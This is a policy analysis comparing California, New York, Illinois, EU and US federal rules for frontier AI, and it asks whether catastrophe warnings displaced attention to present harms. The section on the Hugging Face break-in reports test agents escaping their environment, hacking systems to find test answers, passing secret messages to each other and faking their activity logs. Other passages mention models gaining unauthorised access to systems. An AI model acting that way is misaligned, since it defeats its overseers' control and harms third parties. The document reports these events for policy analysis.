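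The author also used web searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other AI topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most effects were close to zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their normal variation), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. The method assumes that nothing else influenced both sets of searches, which the author admitted is false. Copyright searches also grew strongly over the period. All of this evidence ends in late 2023, only months after the open letters, so it can rule out an immediate collapse of interest in present harms but not a slow decline.

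Newer counts are scarce. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, has counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classes about half of them as mitigating harms. Legislators are willing to propose bills about harm, but this category could include both deepfakes and bioweapons, so the count doesn't show which kind of risk gets more attention. It also gives a bill that nobody expects to pass the same weight as one that a committee spends months on. Even if the bills were sorted accurately by type of risk, the count wouldn't show that one kind had displaced the other, because there is no comparison with a Congress that never heard the warnings.

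No one seems to have published a count that sorts congressional hearings or news coverage by type of AI risk from before 2023 to the present. Researchers could build one from hearing transcripts by recording how much time each witness and legislator spent on extinction, discrimination and other harms, and whether hearings on one subject tended to replace hearings on another.

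## Binding laws in US states and the European Union

The focus of legislators' attention is hard to measure, but the laws they pass are easier to compare. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have binding rules for the most capable AI models. We can check how much accountability remains in each text and compare the start dates with those of rules on present harms.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

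California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, both start with models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the enacted text of SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
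|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers whose model passes the computing line and costs more than $100 million in computing power | Developers whose model passes the computing line, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, and show the attorney general the full version on request | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release or commercial use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent |
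| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical incidents |
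| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies | Damages, punitive damages and court orders | No damages, and court orders only in whistleblower cases |

SB 1047 would have reached step 4 of the accountability scale. An independent auditor would have seen unredacted records every year, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer from breaking the law. SB 53 is now at step 2, a duty to disclose. It also provides for fines, but could reach step 5 only once a developer pays one.

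The required safety plans also differ in content. Under SB 1047, a plan had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out, in enough detail for an outsider to check. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as outside testing and the security of unreleased models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company that wrote that it consults outside testers when it sees fit would probably comply. A company can also rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible.

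SB 53's fines are also much smaller. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for one model would have faced a fine of up to $100 million under SB 1047, and up to $300 million for a later violation. SB 53's limit is $1 million, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company it can fine. But SB 1047 would have reserved those large fines for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state can impose SB 53's smaller fines for a missing report, a false statement about catastrophic risk or a broken promise in the safety plan. That is a gain, since the state can act on a skipped test before anything goes wrong.

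SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule".

SB 53's whistleblower clause is narrower than the one in SB 1047. Suppose an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties thinks a new model is dangerous. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer for telling the attorney general, even if the company had broken no law. SB 53's special protection would not apply. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation, but probably not for reporting a danger that is legal. Late amendments narrowed the clause, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how this weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

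SB 1047's shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers, but the final text applied it only to copies "controlled by a developer", so publishing a model would not have violated it. The duty to take reasonable care that modified versions of a model didn't cause critical harm would have caused them more trouble, because they can test for that risk before release but can't fix problems afterwards.

After the veto, legislators elsewhere also moved away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in July 2025 that the most significant new bills, in California, New York and Michigan, put more weight on transparency, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed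 rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor could simply check whether a company had followed its own plan.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. That September, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that the bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than SB 53, because it had largely kept its stiff fines and covered models derived from the most advanced ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in mid-2026.

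| Law | Main duties | Compared with SB 53 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Stricter, with fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | 4 |
| RAISE Act as amended (starts January 2027) | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Similar, with faster reports, a dedicated state office and fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | 2 |
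| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety protocols and risk assessments, incident reports | Based on the California and New York laws, with further requirements added | At least 2 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. KPMG (2026) suggests that state rules could become a national standard in practice as they converge. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. If so, one large state could raise the standard for the whole country. But convergence can also weaken a strict bill, as the RAISE amendments show.

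### What SB 53 has produced so far

In its first eleven months, SB 53 has produced little that outsiders can count. Developers send their risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. The office doesn't have to say how many risk summaries it received or what it thought of them.

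The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The law added a requirement that companies explain any material change to their plans, and it lets the attorney general take a company to court for breaking its plan.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was partly about what the plan meant, and the watchdog argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

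The allegation, though unproven, is useful evidence for the oversight view. Without SB 53, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise, and the attorney general would have had no specific statute to apply. But the attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and there is no sign that California has since fined anyone under SB 53.

### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

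OpenAI switched off its models' usual safety filters for a hacking test in July 2026. AI agents running on those models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, and KQED reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

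SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Three require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nothing like that happened. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is much closer to what happened because, according to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and takes place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

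State officials decided that the law didn't apply, and KQED reads the exception for evaluations the same way, but the wording leaves some room for doubt. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, whereas this clause covers deceiving the developer. A lawyer could argue that nobody had designed the test to elicit faked logs, so the exception didn't apply. The state would still have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the company that has to report is the first to judge whether it has.

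SB 1047's reporting duty had no exception for evaluations and applied even if no one was hurt. It covered incidents in which a model acted on its own other than at a user's request, or in which technical controls critically failed. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. Wiener is therefore probably right that the bill would have covered the break-in, though OpenAI could have disputed that it demonstrably increased that risk. The bill might not have prevented the test, because its ban on unreasonably risky uses exempted "reasonable evaluation".

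Like the break-in, several other incidents fell outside SB 53. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters linked OpenAI to an episode in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway in November, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of them. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum, but it lets a court order OpenAI to change its practices.

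The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects that accounts of the attack, including OpenAI's, evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the result was foreseeable. The same argument about carelessness could be made against a chemical plant. The complaint supports one of the diversion critics' worries, that talk of uncontrollable machines can make a company's decisions look like an accident of nature.

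### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December California legislators introduced several stronger bills, all of which are still proposals. AB 1, which would toughen SB 53, has a better chance than most because the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the state Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. According to Mowshowitz, it would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, possibly with each version speeding up work on the next) as a catastrophic risk. It would also set up a state centre for frontier AI preparedness.

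AB 1 would place evaluators inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). This would provide stronger oversight than the vetoed SB 1047, because the evaluators could notice a problem during a test, while SB 1047's auditors would have produced a report once a year. AB 1 also addresses the main weaknesses that Ziosi and colleagues had identified a month earlier. They wanted California to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for self-improving AI.

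SB 27 would limit computing power for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for that research. It could also limit how fast AI capabilities advance. In Bovens's terms, these measures are control more than accountability, because the state would decide in advance what developers may do. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. SB 13 appears to build on AB 1.

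Critics who see warnings of catastrophe as a diversion would not have predicted any of this, because they argue that a weak law about catastrophe satisfies legislators. This better supports the oversight view, but for that view to hold, some of the bills must also pass with their penalties intact.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's and the same as AB 1's.

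A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It then has to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than catastrophic risk under California law. In principle, it could cover a model that discriminates on a very large scale.

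A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail to the Act's requirements. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the code had applied to OpenAI's break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to report it, even if no one had been injured. It is less clear whether the code did apply, because at least one of the models was unreleased and the Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

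These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027.

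On paper, the EU has reached steps 3 and 4 of the scale, which is further than SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act go. It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use its enforcement powers, which are only four months old.

### Were rules on present harms slower?

If warnings of catastrophe divert legislators from present harms, rules on those harms should have been delayed or weakened while rules on frontier AI went ahead. The timetables for the two sets of rules seem to fit this pattern slightly.

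| Rule | Main concern | Planned start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophic and other large-scale harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Started on time |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | January 2026 | Started on time |
| EU duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Discrimination and unsafe decisions | August 2026 for most uses | The EU delayed them |
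| EU AI Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by AI | None, as it was still a proposal | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| Colorado's SB 205 | Discrimination by AI | February 2026 | Legislators postponed it to June 2026 |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The liability directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. Inside Global Tech called Colorado's law a landmark when comparing it with SB 1047. In August 2025, Colorado legislators moved the law's start date and went on arguing about how to rewrite it.

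The diversion critics can fairly cite this pattern, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Rules on present harms bind far more businesses than frontier rules do, so they have far more opponents. The Commission justified its delay mainly by the lack of technical standards that businesses needed in order to comply, and it withdrew the liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Neither reason has much to do with extinction. To support their argument here, the critics would need evidence that officials gave up on the high-risk duties because the frontier rules seemed sufficient or more urgent.

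Some rules on present harms also arrived on time. The EU has banned practices such as social scoring, and emotion recognition at work, since February 2025. Its new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, and may restore some of the protection victims lost with the liability directive. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), so legislators there evidently had time to address both present harms and catastrophic risk.

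The high-risk duties might also have been less demanding than they sound. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU's system relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products conform, rather than on independent assessment. Delaying self-certification harms the public less than delaying outside inspection would.

### Do these laws burden small rivals?

SB 53 places lighter duties on smaller developers than on large ones, although the market critics predict that laws like these will crush smaller competitors. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that managed to train a model above California's computing threshold would have to publish seven basic facts when it released the model, such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower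 rules. It wouldn't need a safety plan, and the act sets no penalty for breaching its main duties, because the fines apply only to large developers.

Very few companies were near the threshold in any case. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary. For now, the market critics have almost no evidence from SB 53 to support their case.

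SB 1047 would have been a slightly better example for them because it had no revenue test, so a start-up with rich investors and no customers would have had to pay for yearly audits. But that start-up would already have spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would have been less than 5% of what it spent on computing power.

The stronger rules now proposed would cost more to comply with. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez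 that such requirements could become a regulatory moat if they eventually applied to more companies, but that they might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs.

The cost estimates that critics usually cite are for the EU's high-risk duties, not its frontier rules. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost for a small business with one high-risk system at up to €400,000, largely because it included setting up a full quality-management system, which some companies already have. Even on the lower estimate, these costs fall on thousands of ordinary businesses. The market critics' argument is therefore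 stronger against rules on present harms, which diversion critics want more of, than against rules prompted by fear of catastrophe.

Fixed computing thresholds could become a problem as computing power gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford one. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have exempted these companies, and SB 53's revenue test still exempts them from most of its duties. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue test, and its open-source exemptions don't apply to models classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission can raise the computing threshold, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless the Commission acts as prices fall, small and open-source developers in Europe are the most likely to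 end up with duties meant for the largest companies.

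## Congress and the White House: bills, preemption and voluntary pledges

Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, so California, New York and Illinois have written the American rules. Congress could still override all three states' laws. The main federal proposals since 2025 have therefore involved arguments over both what developers should have to do and whether states may require more. A federal law with mild duties and strong preemption could leave developers less accountable than they are today.

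### Promises, an order and its repeal

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the AI industry could do significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a developer's licence for breaking the agency's safety standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. A licensing agency would have put developers at step 4 of the accountability scale, but Congress didn't create one.

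Two months later the Biden administration instead obtained promises, as a first step, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, let outsiders do some of the testing, guard their models against theft, label AI-generated content, and study bias and privacy.

Such promises didn't put off binding rules for long within the executive branch, though diversion critics would expect them to. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that imposed a duty to disclose (step 2). It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

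The theory fits Congress better, because Congress passed nothing, but it rarely regulates technology companies whatever they promise. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group on AI recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of that either.

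President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The computing threshold has outlasted the order because California reused it in SB 1047 and SB 53.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

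Warnings of extinction seem to have played only a small part in the removal of the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, was mainly worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the moratorium would stop states from protecting their residents. Two months later California passed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk that the moratorium would probably have made unenforceable. Concern about present harms thus helped such a law take effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the two concerns compete.

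Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, and threatened some of the states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order could work only if the administration won in court or deterred legislators. It didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois from following in 2026. It may have made New York more willing to weaken its bill, though industry lobbying would also explain that.

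### September 2026

The events of September 2026 suggest that warnings alone do not produce federal rules. Employees of the leading laboratories were predicting catastrophe in public, and Amodei, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight. Trump led the opposition to more oversight. According to ABC News, Vice President JD Vance urged caution and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who used to run a technology business, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

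On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators could hardly have put it together in two days, so work on it probably began after the summer's incidents or earlier. They wanted to give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explained that officials could also have blocked unsafe models, but that the draft still overrode state AI laws.

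Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a different bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Later in the month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements.

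None of these became law. On 28 September, after insiders had spent three weeks talking about the end of humanity, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on how AI affects household electricity bills. This is close to what the little-effect view predicts.

The warnings may have had more effect on which groups campaigned together. On 16 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to Senate leaders with more than a dozen other organisations. The Future of Life Institute and other groups that warn of extinction signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which mostly work on everyday harms. In the letter they called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for binding government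 standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted any federal law to set minimum rules that states could add to. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Later reports name SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control.

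| Layer | What it involves | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks | The company | Standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal check | Making sure the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | A separate team in the company | 31 December 2026 |
| External check | Judging whether the controls work | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | 31 December 2026 |
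| Board oversight | Receiving reports from everyone above and making sure someone fixes the faults | An independent committee of the company's board | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's first layer includes making sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, so the incidents' influence on the accord is at least as clear as that of the warnings.

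A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later agreed the deadlines with the companies, on 3 December. It had adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Nothing happens to a company that misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. IT之家's Chinese account of the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. Until the parties agree what a company should monitor, an auditor would find it hard to say that it had failed to do so.

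Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, so it is a voluntary promise (step 1), even though an outside auditor sounds like step 3. The company chooses the auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Some of these committees will also be less independent than others. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it would be punishing the false claim, not the missing audit.

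Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". This is probably the best recent example for critics who see the warnings as a diversion, since executives warned of disaster and the president responded by inviting them to supervise themselves. The example is weaker because the accord did not take the pressure off Congress, and legislators published tougher proposals within two months.

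The administration may also have taken a firmer step in October. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, describes a requirement that all AI companies report and fix security incidents, introduced after an Anthropic model used government systems without permission. If the summary is accurate, developers now have a federal duty to disclose (step 2), but the administration hadn't decided what would happen to a company that ignored it.

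Although Trump has resisted new rules, his administration restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's AI models in June. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a bill that would require federal approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Informal approval gives the government some control over developers, but without a statute it is hard for a developer to know what officials want, or for anyone else to know why they approved a model.

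### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Developers could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

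In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. These included the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office said would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety groups also disliked the preemption. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft turned the floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI had already begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

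In late July the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers into tiers, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
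| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside verifier see unredacted records at any time |

The market critics should find it hard to explain this as protection for the leaders, since the heaviest duties fall only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. A rival that has spent $9 billion would not need a permanent verifier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt more companies but could not extend the duties to smaller ones. A company that grew past a threshold would still take on the heavier duties.

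Several parts of the bill are much stronger than SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer pays for the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines critical safety incidents to include "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt or it happens during a test. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have counted, although OpenAI could have disputed this because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

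The verifier must decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 20%, the expected damage would be $200 billion and the model would fail. This test is sensible for large accidents but gives much less guidance about extinction, because the verifier would have to put a price on the survival of humanity, and almost any price seems arbitrary.

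If a verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and needs fresh evidence for each renewal. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. This takes the bill to step 4 for emergencies. But the bill would bar federal officials from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, which would also limit what an administration can do by informal pressure.

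The sponsors narrowed the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, all of which the summary names as targets. The summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June preemption would have lapsed after three years. A Californian child safety law was less exposed to preemption under the July bill than under the June draft, but SB 53 may have been more exposed.

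The FRONTIER Act also contains none of the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, which calls them the draft's best provision. An engineer who reported a danger to the government through the bill's own reporting channel could lose their job for it.

Some critics of the June draft nevertheless viewed the bill more favorably. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The bill went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

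### The November bills

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update would let states keep stronger laws and officials order a developer to correct its faults. Obernolte, whose name came first on the July bill, hasn't formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

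On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" and says "No industry gets to police itself", which reads like a reply to the accord. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

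A fuller draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal bills and compare it with the new FRONTIER Act and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows how much the proposals changed in six months.

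| Proposal | State laws on frontier AI | Main powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Overridden for three years | Published frameworks, audits, daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overridden, with no stated end | Yearly audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Stronger laws survive | Licensed verifiers, orders to correct faults, power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
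| SAFE AI Act | Stronger laws survive | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, power to block a release, liability when a model harms third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws survive | A licence for each advanced model before release |

By October, Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER.

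The SAFE AI draft also has a new provision that would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research.

### Warnings, incidents or the midterms

Between the June draft and the November bills, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, insiders at the leading laboratories issued their warnings, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Any of these events could explain why federal bills became stricter, but the dates rule out some combinations.

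The duties about catastrophic risk were already in the June draft, so none of the three events caused them. The draft mostly copied what states had already enacted. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from the Future of Privacy Forum, places the draft just after Illinois passed its law. Older warnings probably deserve some credit for these duties, because they helped produce the state laws that Congress was copying and trying to replace.

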